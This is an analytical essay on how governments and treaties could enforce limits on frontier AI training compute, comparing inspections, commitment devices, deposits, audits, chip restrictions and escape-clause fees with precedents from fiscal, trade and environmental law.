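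In the first 25 years of the EU's Stability and Growth Pact, no country paid a fine for its deficit. The EU fined Spain about €19 million in 2015 because officials in the region of Valencia had misreported health spending. Ministers may find it easier to punish false figures than bad ones, since false figures are harder to blame on a recession and the fines are small. A compute treaty could likewise be flexible about overruns that states declare but strict about those they hide.

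### Who could declare a violation of an AI treaty

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state that suspects a violation first tells the accused state, which must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that doesn't settle the matter, the complaining state can turn to an Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China. The council can order a "challenge inspection", and the accused state must then open the site within 24 hours. If everyone cooperates, inspectors could be inside about a week after the first complaint. A country can receive at most 20 such inspections a year, and it has a say in choosing the inspectors.

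However, the council needs consensus to order an inspection or to take any other action. The draft does not bar a member from deciding its own case, so the United States or China could apparently block both an inspection of its own territory and a finding against it. France and Germany, by contrast, needed other countries' votes to block action against them. States outside the council would have no veto.

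If the council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which range from cyberattacks to military strikes. A state with credible evidence may also take Protective Actions without the council's approval, although except in emergencies it should try measures such as sanctions first. The council would review the action afterwards, again by consensus. Because of the consensus rule, if one of the two leading powers cheated, the other would have to act alone. The other parties promise not to retaliate against a measured Protective Action, but nobody could hold a nuclear power to that promise after an attack on its data centres.

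The council can also amend the treaty. It has to explain its proposals to the other parties, but they have no vote. Scher and colleagues argue that the need for consensus protects the limits from short-term pressure. Consensus would stop one power from loosening the limits alone, but both powers could still agree to overlook a violation or raise the ceiling, and that possibility makes renegotiation a problem.

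A state that wants to leave the treaty must give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters before leaving. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are hard to build, since sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme. A great power that had decided to race would be even less likely to give up its chips.

The 2023 draft of a worldwide moratorium calls for states to resolve disputes by negotiation and leaves the creation of an enforcement agency to later talks.

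### How fast inspectors could find a violation

Detection time depends mainly on whether the chips are at a site inspectors know about. Scher and colleagues would have each state update its register of large clusters every 90 days, with inspectors initially present at the sites. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if states let them in. Inspectors should then discover missing chips in about three months. In the repeated game, that is fast enough even if states forgive 80% of violations.

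It is harder to establish what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure such things as power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The last three need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. States could probably get around the first three until researchers make substantial progress on them. Scher and Thiergart also expect most technical methods to take years to develop, though they think engineers could design and test one device for existing chips in less than two years.

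Baker and colleagues aim to detect the use of thousands of advanced chips over several months. Five thousand H100s running at half speed for three months perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly twenty times the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose. Methods designed for violations of that size might miss a run only slightly over the ceiling.

Hidden facilities are the hardest case. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate the visibility of facilities of different sizes, and the time each would take to reach 10²⁴ FLOP follows from the speed of its chips.

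| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at half speed | How visible the facility is |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 8 months | fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary cooling |
| 1,000 | 23 days | has cooling equipment like a hospital's or a hotel's |
| 10,000 | 56 hours | usually detectable by satellite unless someone conceals it |
| 100,000 | less than 6 hours | difficult to conceal, but not impossible |

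A facility with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs unusually large cooling equipment for its size. In a small test, one program for recognising data centres in satellite images found all those above 10 megawatts and none of those below. Intelligence agencies may do better, but at these speeds they would have to find the facility before the run starts, or the state would already have its model by the time they found it.

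The basic condition assumes that a forgiven state goes back to earning 3 per quarter like everyone else. If it keeps using the illegal model and earns 4 instead, forgiving half of all violations cuts the permitted detection time from three quarters to two. If states forgive 80% of violations, a state gains by cheating however quickly it is caught. Forgiveness should therefore at least require the violator to delete the model, although inspectors would struggle to prove that no copy remained.

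Because secret data centres are hard to find, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the few factories that make them. That works well for new chips but not for those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which researchers had traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that around a million might remain unaccounted for. One per cent of that million would be enough for the 56-hour run.

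### A shrinking time to respond

The time available to respond may also shrink while a treaty is in force. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. At the start of the pause, the follower would need twelve months of secret work to catch up. But both countries keep installing chips for permitted uses, so a secret project that starts later has more computing power. Catching up would take 8.6 months if the project started after one year and 5.7 months if after two, even though the visible gap between the countries has not changed.

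Inspectors therefore have to work faster as the pause goes on, which costs more. Neither country will pay more for inspections than it gains from the treaty, and with Gan's illustrative figures, inspections become too expensive after about 19 months. Halving their cost extends this to nearly 32 months, while doubling it means the treaty never starts. If the leader also needs two months to restart development after a discovery, the limit falls to about 11 months. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months from the start, so the treaty would need much cheaper inspections to begin.

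In Gan's main example, the victim of a breach restarts its own development, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. In another version, an immediate race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, so the victim would rather keep waiting, and at first nothing deters a breach. After six months of safety research, a race is safe enough to make its threat to restart development believable, but by the eleventh month the inspections cost too much.

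Gan does not consider whether the two countries might forgive the violation and resume the pause, which would be worth 2.5 to each before the cost of inspections. Both would prefer that to the race. If the countries in the main example forgave half of all violations, they could sustain the treaty for only about two weeks instead of 19 months. If they forgave 80%, the treaty would never start.

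## Devices that make a limit harder to lift

Two countries that lose nothing by forgiving each other will be tempted to do so, as will a government that loses nothing by waiving its own cap. A commitment device makes whoever grants relief lose something by it, or gives the decision to somebody else. In the example of the five developers, enforcing the cap brings a benefit of 10 and a loss of 4 per company, so the regulator gives in once three exceed it. If the regulator also lost 4 by granting a waiver, it would hold out against three companies, because it would lose 12 by enforcing the cap and 14 by waiving it (the benefit of 10 plus the added 4). It would still give in to four. If the added loss were more than 10, it would enforce the cap even against all five.

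Such a device protects a limit only to the extent that the device itself is hard to remove, and the government that wants to grant relief can often remove it.

### An enforcer who values the limit more

The economist Kenneth Rogoff suggested in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985) that a government tempted to cause inflation should hand monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. If people believe the banker will keep inflation low, they settle for smaller wage rises, which makes low inflation easier to achieve. Kleit's bureau is an enforcer of this kind. But Rogoff also showed that the banker should not care about inflation alone, because such a banker would do too little to protect jobs during an economic shock.

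The same is true of a compute cap. Suppose that the cap is worth 10 to society nine times out of ten. One time in ten, it turns out to do harm of 30, perhaps because a country outside the cap is about to overtake everyone inside it. An enforcer who values the cap at b more than society does will enforce it against all five developers in the normal case if

10 + b > 20

and will lift a harmful cap that developers have obeyed if

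b < 30

The best enforcer therefore has a b between 10 and 30. Developers still have a one-in-ten chance of relief, but they would start preparing to exceed the cap only if that chance reached one in six.

Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, found that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation on average, without clearly slower growth or higher unemployment. Independence may not be the only cause, since a public that hates inflation also tends to elect governments that leave the bank alone.

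Bennett McCallum objected in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence* (1995) that delegation only moves the problem, because the government can take the power back. In March 2021, Turkey's central bank raised its main interest rate from 17% to 19%. Two days later President Erdoğan dismissed its governor, the third to lose the job in less than two years. Inflation passed 85% in October 2022.

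The officials that the American AI bills rely on have little protection against dismissal. The Frontier Act, for example, relies on the commerce secretary, whom a president can dismiss at any time. A board whose members served long, staggered terms would be harder to overrule, to the extent that the courts let Congress protect members from dismissal. But a president could still replace them with opponents of the cap as their terms ended, and Congress could cut the board's budget. It may also be hard to find members who understand frontier training and have no stake in a company that does it.

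### Automatic budget cuts

In December 1985 Congress tried to make enforcement of a limit automatic. The Gramm–Rudman–Hollings Act set yearly targets for the federal deficit that fell to zero by 1991. If forecasts showed the deficit more than $10 billion above the target, the law required across-the-board cuts, half from defence and half from other programmes. It exempted Social Security and some other spending.

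The law left the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to decide when the forecasts required cuts. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down that part of the law because Congress could remove the Comptroller General and so had kept control over an executive task. In 1987 Congress gave the task to the president's budget office and set easier targets.

| Budget year | Target set in 1985 ($ billion) | Target set in 1987 ($ billion) | Actual deficit ($ billion) |
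|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 172 | – | 221 |
| 1987 | 144 | – | 150 |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 153 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 221 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 | 269 |

The government missed every target, partly because the law tested each year's forecast deficit rather than the actual one. This rewarded optimistic forecasts. Congress also moved a military payday into an earlier budget year to make the next one look better. The further the deficit was over the limit, the larger the required cuts were and the less believable the threat to make them. By the autumn of 1990, the law would have required cuts of about $85 billion, roughly a third of the spending it could cut. Congress and President George H. W. Bush replaced the targets with other budget rules instead.

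The automatic spending cuts in the Budget Control Act of 2011 took effect. The law, which ended that year's confrontation over the debt limit, required a committee of 12 lawmakers to agree on savings. If they failed, the automatic cuts would reduce spending by about $1.2 trillion over a decade, in ways meant to be unacceptable to both parties. The committee did not reach agreement, and after a two-month delay, cuts of about $85 billion began in March 2013.

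Congress first eased the budget cuts where the harm was easy to see. In April 2013 the cuts forced air-traffic controllers to take unpaid leave, which delayed flights, and within a week Congress let their agency move money to bring them back. Preschool programmes for poor families, which had to drop about 57,000 children, got no similar relief that spring. In December Congress raised the next two years' spending limits by $63 billion, and it raised later years' limits in 2015, 2018 and 2019.

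A third law, the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010, requires automatic cuts to Medicare and some other programmes if new tax and benefit laws add to the deficit. It produced no cuts in its first fifteen years. Congress exempted the 2017 tax cuts and postponed the spending cuts that the 2021 pandemic relief would have caused.

The difference between the last two laws probably comes from who wanted relief. In 2013 both parties disliked the cuts but could not agree on what should replace them. Hardly anyone in either party wants to cut Medicare, and cancelling those cuts requires no replacement. So an automatic penalty is likely to last longer if some of the people who must agree to remove it would rather keep it.

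A law could charge AI companies for each FLOP above a cap, or bar any company that exceeds it from federal contracts. Fewer people would oppose a charge that only the violator pays than a shutdown that disrupts millions of users. Repealing a law normally takes as many votes as passing one. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, puts that number at 60 in the Senate, or 67 there and 290 in the House if the president vetoes the bill. But Congress can change taxes through a special budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, so a charge might be easier to repeal than a ban. A president could also promise not to collect the charge, as happened with enforcement of the TikTok ban.

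### The hazardous-waste hammer

Congress has had more success with automatic penalties for agencies that fail to write rules, which lawyers call statutory hammers. In 1984, impatient with the EPA for doing little over a decade to set standards for hazardous waste, Congress passed a law that would ban companies from putting untreated waste in or on land, one category at a time, on fixed dates. If the EPA issued a treatment standard in time, companies could keep disposing of waste that met it.

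Karkkainen (2006) reports in *Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation* that the EPA met the deadline for every category. The threatened ban also gave the waste industry a reason to supply the information the agency needed and not to obstruct its work, because companies that would normally have gained from delay stood to lose their main means of disposal.

Ordinary deadlines have a much worse record. Mastrodimos (2023), in *Self-Imposed Agency Deadlines*, reports that agencies missed more than 1,400 deadlines set by Congress between 1995 and 2014 and met fewer than half. Wu (2025), in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation*, cites a finding that the EPA missed 256 of 338 deadlines under amendments to the Clean Air Act. A deadline still speeds up a rule by about 100 days on average. But if an agency misses it, someone has to sue, and courts often respond by setting a later date, whereas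 a hammer takes effect without a lawsuit.

Some of the missed deadlines were impossible to meet. Congress gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission three years to decide on a nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain and then stopped paying for the work. Wu therefore thinks penalties work best when an agency is unwilling to act, and less well when it lacks staff or money. An agency threatened with a penalty may also neglect its other duties.

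The waste law succeeded, but the EPA never tested whether Congress would have let the ban take full effect. The law also allowed the EPA to postpone a ban for up to two years if the country lacked treatment capacity. An agency can escape a hammer, the default that applies if it misses its deadline, by issuing a weak rule. A hammer also works only if the agency wants to avoid the default. A 1990 food-labelling law may have put little pressure on the agency, because its own proposed rules would take effect if it did not finish the final ones.

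A hammer for AI might ban the release of models above a certain size from 2028 unless an agency had published standards for testing them. Under the EU's AI Act, late technical standards became a reason to postpone companies' duties. With a hammer, late standards would keep new models off the market, so developers would have a strong reason to help finish them. Lifland and colleagues describe something similar, a complete pause on improving frontier models until rules are ready that would let training resume. However, an agency whose leaders wanted a pause might let the ban take effect.

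### Citizens, rivals and states

Another device is to let people outside the federal government enforce the limit, so that a president can't waive it alone. Only the Attorney General could enforce the TikTok ban, so a few letters from the Justice Department were enough to bring the app back. If states could also have collected the penalties, Apple and Google would have needed a promise from each state not to enforce the ban.

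Many American environmental laws allow citizen suits, in which private people sue polluters or an agency that neglects its duties. Mastrodimos cites a count of 141 suits between 2005 and 2015 over missed deadlines for protecting endangered species. In an earlier case, a judge called the EPA's six-year delay "egregious" and set new deadlines. But suits take staff away from other work, and plaintiffs have to show that the violation harms them personally.

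A law could let developers that respected a compute cap sue those that exceeded it, even if the government had granted a waiver. Rivals can usually show harm more easily than other plaintiffs. Suppose a company would gain 10 by exceeding the cap if it received a waiver and lose 2 if it did not. It would exceed the cap if it put the chance of a waiver above about 17%. If its rivals had an even chance of winning 10 from it in court after a waiver, its expected gain would fall to 5, and the chance of a waiver would have to be above about 29%. The threat of lawsuits would be weaker if most developers exceeded the cap, because few would be left to sue.

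Several lawsuits now ask courts to restrict AI development under existing law. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them from developing or deploying new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law and argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computer systems.

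Private plaintiffs can use that law only if they have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they have had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harm from AI models. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the nonprofits may well meet this requirement. They will find it harder to persuade a judge to halt an entire industry's research. In an earlier case, described in Today Headline's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a resident of Hawaii asked a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company could show they were safe. OpenAI replied that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president.

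States have sued too, and they do not face the same difficulty in showing harm. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September Florida asked a judge to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. After Florida filed it, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until they had more safeguards. The company had its own safety reasons to pause, so the motion may not have been the cause. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, partly to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they share human values.

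These cases test whether outsiders can obtain a limit where none exists. Enforcing a compute cap would be simpler, because a judge would only have to decide whether a company had exceeded it, but slow litigation would still be a problem. The Federal Trade Commission sued Meta in 2020 for monopolising social networking and lost in November 2025, partly because the market had changed during the case. *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Batt and Dinçer, 2025) describes a wider concern that technology develops faster than antitrust cases. To be effective, a suit over a five-month training run would have to stop the run at the start.

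Congress could stop states from enforcing their own limits by passing a law that overrides them. A bipartisan draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would do this for rules on frontier model safety and catastrophic risk, according to Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming 'Tokenocracy' Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026). President Trump also called for a single national standard instead of "50 discordant state ones" in a December 2025 executive order, quoted in Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Plaintiffs can also drop a case in return for money or promises, as Legion dropped its suit over Fable 5 once it had the model back.

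### Limits on chips and construction

A government could also restrict access to chips before developers buy them. On Kydland and Prescott's flood plain, nobody would have asked for dams if people had been unable to buy bricks to build houses there. If developers cannot get chips for large training runs, a cap leaves no expensive equipment idle, and a waiver is worth less because they would have to wait for the chips before they could use it.

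In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed what they call a hardwired pause of about ten years. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can run finished models but leave out or restrict certain operations that only training needs. Two of the researchers, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explain in the Nautilus article *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that such chips could also block any model that had not passed safety tests.

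The plan depends on advanced chips being made by only a few companies. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print them, and it gets its mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen write in the Indian newspaper Mint that governments would phase out existing training chips once enough inference-only chips were available. Declared research could continue on training chips at internationally governed sites.

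After the phase-out, companies would no longer have the chips to train models, even if a president waived the limit. Some companies would also have reasons to oppose a waiver. One type of inference-only chip has a particular model built into it, so new models would make the chip obsolete. The three researchers also warn that developers of existing frontier models could become "privileged monopolists" during a pause. If so, they might lobby to keep the pause in place.

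The plan is weakest during the transition, because a waiver is as useful as ever while the old chips are still in the data centres. Better training methods are also a problem for the plan. Fithian estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, and a training run that large would be very hard to hide. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling by two-thirds a year, the same job would take about 3,700 chips after three years and about 400 after five. A pause would probably slow this progress by making experiments harder, but the three researchers acknowledge that how long a pause can last depends on how fast training methods improve.

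Nobody has tried this with AI chips. *AI breakout time* cites the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a precedent. Breakout time is how long a country would need to get what the rules forbid after deciding to break them. Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium and dismantled about two-thirds of its centrifuges, which raised its breakout time for one bomb's worth of material from two or three months to about a year. The United States left the deal in 2018, Iran began to exceed its limits in 2019, and by 2022 American officials estimated the breakout time at a few weeks.

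A commitment device is supposed to survive changes in politics, and the physical limits did not hold either government to the deal. This is a weakness even if, as *AI breakout time* argues, the deal failed for political reasons that had little to do with this part of its design. The limits did mean that Iran needed a long time to rebuild what it had given up, which gave other countries time to respond.

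Another proposal would give a foreign government power to enforce the limit. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends Plan A, under which chips in data centres would eventually carry software that lets either the United States or China halt their work at any time. An American president could not dismiss the Chinese officials responsible or waive the limit without China's consent. But either country could also use this power in an unrelated dispute over trade or territory, a risk neither is likely to accept easily.

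Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want to ban the construction of additional AI computing power in the United States, as well as related exports, according to Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*. This would also prevent idle investment, but it would do much more harm because it would stop companies from building data centres to serve customers with existing models. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, gives broad bans on new data centres as an example of poorly reasoned policy. With many customers waiting for capacity, the pressure for waivers would be strong from the start.

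### Forfeitable deposits

A developer could instead be allowed to buy its chips after depositing money that it would lose if it exceeded the cap. The effect depends on what happens to the deposit after a waiver. The table adds a deposit of 6 to the same example.

| Terms | Gain if waived | Loss if enforced | Chance of a waiver needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deposit | 10 | 2 | 17% |
| Company gets the deposit back after a waiver | 10 | 8 | 44% |
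| Company loses the deposit even after a waiver | 4 | 8 | 67% |

If the company would lose a deposit of more than 10 for exceeding the cap, with or without a waiver, it would not exceed the cap even if it were certain of getting one. For this to be believable, a trustee would have to hold the deposit and be required to pay it to someone else, such as developers that complied.

Since 1977, American coal companies have had to guarantee the cost of restoring land before they mine it. Some states let companies that seemed financially strong back the guarantee with only their own promise. In 2015 and 2016, three of the largest went bankrupt with more than $2 billion of these promises outstanding. Wyoming agreed to accept a priority claim of about $61 million from one of them, Alpha Natural Resources, in place of $411 million. The state had little choice at the time, because insisting on the full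 amount could have closed the mines. The companies later replaced most of the promises with outside guarantees.

An AI developer should deposit cash or easily sold securities rather than a promise or its own shares, which would lose value just when the authorities needed them. The deposit would have to be very large, because frontier developers may have tens of billions of dollars at stake. Smaller companies might be unable to afford one, but a high enough compute cap would not affect them.

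### Auditing how companies divide their compute

A government can waive a limit most easily when nobody knows a company has exceeded it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposed a way to check how companies divide their computing power between research and other uses. Each company would record how many chip-hours every job used, who ran it and for what purpose. It would then sort the jobs, partly with AI, and count any that help make models more capable as capabilities work, even if they also help safety. It would publish the totals about every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

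In one example, a company uses 66% of its computing power for capabilities work when there is no limit. Under a limit, it uses 20% for capabilities work and 51% to serve customers. The company would also publish descriptions of perhaps 30 of its other research projects, chosen at random, with larger projects more likely to be picked. If 10% of the computing power assigned to other research really went to capabilities work, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one such project. If 2% did, the chance would be 45%. Readers would still have to recognise the project from its description.

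Dean and Larsen do not think this basic version could verify a slowdown, because a binding limit would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that additional measures could keep the error to about 6% even then, but no company has yet used such a system. If the error is 6% of all computing power, a company that reported 20% for capabilities work might be using 26%. In Lifland and colleagues' example split, only 5% is left for unpublished research and training, so the error could more than double that share. The method therefore suits moderate limits better than very tight ones.

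Dean and Larsen's main worries include computing power that a company uses outside its own records and capabilities work that it misclassifies. They note that either can happen without deliberate deception. They want companies to include the figures first in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires of large developers, and later in financial reports or other documents where false statements carry real penalties. According to Fist and colleagues, companies currently have no legal duty to disclose most information about how they automate AI research.

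Good measurement has helped enforce other limits. From 1995, large American power plants had to measure their sulphur dioxide emissions continuously and hold a permit for every ton. A plant without enough permits automatically owed $2,000 for each ton it had no permit for, far more than a permit usually cost, and had to make up the shortfall the next year. Nearly all the plants complied. However, capabilities research is much harder to define than a ton of sulphur dioxide.

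An audit makes it harder for officials to quietly ignore a violation, though it cannot stop a government from granting a waiver. The audit could also help the other devices by giving a court or trustee evidence to act on. Officials who wanted to loosen the limit unnoticed would have to change the definitions, for example by counting some model training as safety research. The auditor should therefore publish every change of method and recalculate earlier figures to match.

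### Who can undo each device

The devices differ most in how many people must agree to remove them and how long a developer must then wait to benefit.

| Device | Who can undo it | How quickly | Main cost of undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent enforcer | The president, if courts allow dismissal, or Congress | Days to months | Criticism and possible lawsuits |
| Automatic penalty | Congress and the president | Days if they agree, years if they don't | Agreeing on a replacement, if one is needed |
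| Statutory hammer | Congress, or the agency by issuing a weak rule | Any time before the deadline | Defending the weak rule in public and in court |
| Suits by citizens, rivals and states | Congress, or the plaintiffs by settling | Months or years | Winning enough votes, or paying the plaintiffs |
| Limit on chip production | The governments that control the supply | Years, once the old chips are gone | Making new chips and replacing unsuitable ones |
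| Deposit with a trustee | Congress, until the trustee has paid out | Weeks to months | Compensating those entitled to the money |
| Published audits | The agency or the company, by changing definitions | By the next report | Explaining the change |

The chip limit is the hardest to undo, but it would need wide agreement to begin and years to take effect. A single country could introduce deposits and audits much sooner. They would also work well together, because an audit could show that a company had exceeded the cap, and the trustee could then pay out the deposit without waiting for a regulator to decide. Congress could still repeal both, but developers would have to persuade a majority of lawmakers rather than one official.

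### When the limit is a mistake

All these devices would also make a bad limit harder to lift. A cap might rest on a danger that turns out to be small, or hold back a model that could have helped against a pandemic. Safety research might also make the cap unnecessary sooner than lawmakers expected. In Rogoff's terms, the country would have chosen an enforcer who puts too much weight on preventing harm from AI.

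Suppose making a cap impossible to waive brings a benefit of 10 if the cap is right and does harm of 30 if it is wrong. It is worth doing only if the chance that the cap is wrong is below

10 / (10 + 30) = 25%

If a wrong cap did harm of 30 every year and took three years to undo, the chance that the cap was wrong would have to be below 10%. Building a limit into hardware therefore requires much more confidence that it is right than passing one that Congress can repeal in a few months.

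A commitment device that relies on a terrible penalty is a good one only if the penalty never has to be used. Congress never meant the automatic spending cuts of 2013 to happen, but they did, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that they would leave the country with about 750,000 fewer jobs by the end of that year.

*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that people will demand stricter rules as AI becomes more capable, and that an indefinite pause might come to seem reasonable. If so, the danger is that governments will keep a limit too long rather than waive it too easily. Polls give some support to the prediction about public demand. Wiblin reports that four in five Americans want AI safety rules even if they slow development.

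Limits can outlast their reasons. In 1973 the United States banned civilian aircraft from flying faster than sound over land because of the noise. Because the rule limited speed rather than noise, it also applied to quieter designs that engineers developed later, and no president ordered its repeal until 2025. A compute cap has the same weakness, since it limits training operations rather than the danger they may create. But supersonic airliners had few powerful supporters in the United States for most of that time, whereas frontier AI developers are among the richest companies in the world and would press for relief from the first day.

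A cap that is easy to lift is also risky, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once others have copied it. A mistaken cap can do permanent harm too, for instance to patients who die waiting for a treatment, but the authorities can correct it for the future. This favours some protection against hasty waivers when the danger is severe, but not a permanent lock, because the right FLOP threshold keeps changing. A lock that expires after three years would limit the damage from a mistake, but developers could order chips in the second year to be ready for the fourth.

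## When permitted exceptions strengthen a limit

Lawmakers can state in the law who may exceed a cap, on what grounds, and what they must give in return. Economists call such a provision an escape clause. It gives lawmakers an alternative to a cap that is easy to lift or one that nobody can lift.

A limit can be easier to enforce if it allows exceptions at a high price. In the example of the five developers, the regulator gives in because it can only enforce the cap against everyone or waive it for everyone. If the developers with the most at stake can pay to exceed the cap, and the others find the price too high, the regulator never has to choose between the two.

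### A fee for exceeding the cap

Suppose that each run above the cap does harm h = 8 to the public, and that the five developers would gain 2, 4, 7, 12 and 20 from one. The law lets any of them exceed the cap for a fee f. A developer pays only if it would gain more than f, so setting f equal to h allows only the runs whose gains exceed their harm.

| Rule | Runs above the cap | Developers' gains | Harm | Net gain to society |
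|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap waived for everyone | 5 | 45 | 40 | 5 |
| Cap enforced without exceptions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fee of 3 | 4 | 43 | 32 | 11 |
| Fee of 8 | 2 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| Fee of 15 | 1 | 20 | 8 | 12 |

The fee does not change the totals, because the public receives what the developer pays. With a fee of 8, the government collects 16, which makes up for the harm from both runs. It loses nothing by insisting on the fee, whereas it would lose by insisting on a shutdown.

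The fee still works only if developers believe that the government will collect it. The developer that would gain 7 will go ahead if it sees more than a one-in-eight chance that the government will waive the fee, because it then expects to pay less than 7.

### How much an exit should cost

Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) argues that a government should appoint a strict central banker, of the kind Rogoff suggested, but keep the power to overrule the banker if it accepts a penalty for doing so. In normal times the banker follows a strict policy. After an extreme shock, the banker relaxes it just enough that the government has no reason to step in, so the government gets the flexibility it needs without ever using its power.

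With the figures from Rogoff's case, a president would gain 10 by overruling the enforcer of a useful cap that all five developers had exceeded, and 30 by lifting a cap that was doing serious harm. If overruling the enforcer also carries a penalty of more than 10 but less than 30, the president will do it only to lift the harmful cap. The enforcer can foresee this and will lift that cap before the president intervenes.

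In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) apply similar reasoning to trade agreements. Governments cannot predict when a struggling industry will demand protection. In their model, two countries first agree on a penalty for temporary breaches and then play a repeated game. A country that accepts the penalty keeps its reputation and resumes cooperating in the next period.

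In the compute treaty between two states, each state gains 3 per quarter while the treaty holds and 1 after it collapses, and values each quarter at 0.9 times the one before. Preserving the treaty for future quarters is therefore worth 0.9 × 2 / 0.1 = 18 to each state. Exceeding the cap normally gains a state 2 in the current quarter, but in a crisis it gains 25. Without an escape clause, the state will break the treaty in a crisis, because 25 exceeds 18. With one, it will accept the penalty and stay in the treaty, as long as the penalty is below 18. If the penalty is below 2, however, the state will exceed the cap every quarter.

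Trade rules offer some evidence that the conditions attached to an exception affect how often it is used. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a country that used the main escape clause had to compensate exporters or accept retaliation. Countries used it only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. Over a shorter period, they used the rules against unfairly cheap imports, which required no compensation, more than 2,000 times. They also pressed exporters into "voluntary" limits on sales. To encourage countries to use the escape clause again, governments later banned those limits and ruled out retaliation during the first three years of its use. If a compute cap had a general exception with demanding conditions and a research exception with easy ones, developers would probably describe many large runs as research.

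If exceptions are too hard to use, members can end up abandoning the limit altogether. In the European exchange-rate system of the early 1990s, governments became less and less willing to let members adjust their rates, and Britain and Italy left in 1992. Traders who expected the pound to fall had sold it, which made its rate more expensive to defend. An exception should therefore not depend on conditions that the people hoping for it can create. If a law lifted the compute cap whenever enforcement would seriously damage the economy, developers could together build so much that enforcing the cap would cause that damage.

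Rosendorff and Milner also note that arms-control treaties seldom allow temporary breaches, and suggest that leaders face fewer sudden domestic demands over arms control than over trade. A compute treaty would have features of both. Companies would lobby for relief as they do in trade, but a single breach could do lasting harm.

### When the penalty itself has limits

The right penalty for exceeding a limit may be higher than any the authorities can impose. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Limited Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2022) studies governments that like to overspend and know better than the public when extra spending is needed. Punishing them also hurts the public, and the penalty cannot exceed a maximum. For a broad range of possible shocks, the best rule is a deficit limit looser than the one society would choose if it could enforce any limit, with the maximum penalty for any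 breach.

It can even be best to set a limit that the government will sometimes break, if the available penalties are weak and the shocks that lead to a breach are rare. For example, suppose a strict compute cap is worth 10 in a year when developers respect it. In a crisis year, they exceed it and accept the penalty, and society loses a total of 15. A looser cap is worth 6 every year because developers always respect it. If one year in ten is a crisis, the strict cap is worth 7.5 on average, which is better than the looser cap. If three years in ten are crises, the strict cap is worth only 2.5, which is worse. The two caps are equally good when the chance of a crisis is 16%.

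In Halac and Yared's model, small penalties for small breaches do worse than a single large one. The model assumes that society can commit itself to the penalties it announces, so this result may not count against the graduated measures in the AI Kill Switch Act. If a regulator cannot make that commitment, a slowdown may be the largest penalty it can credibly threaten.

### Harm that no fee can cover

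To set a fee equal to the expected harm, a regulator has to know how likely the harm is. Suppose a training run has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The right fee is $100 billion, and the developer has to pay it in advance because it could not pay $10 trillion afterwards. If the chance is 0.01%, the right fee is $1 billion. A developer that expects to gain $20 billion would pay the lower fee but not the higher one, so whether the run goes ahead depends on a probability that nobody can measure well.

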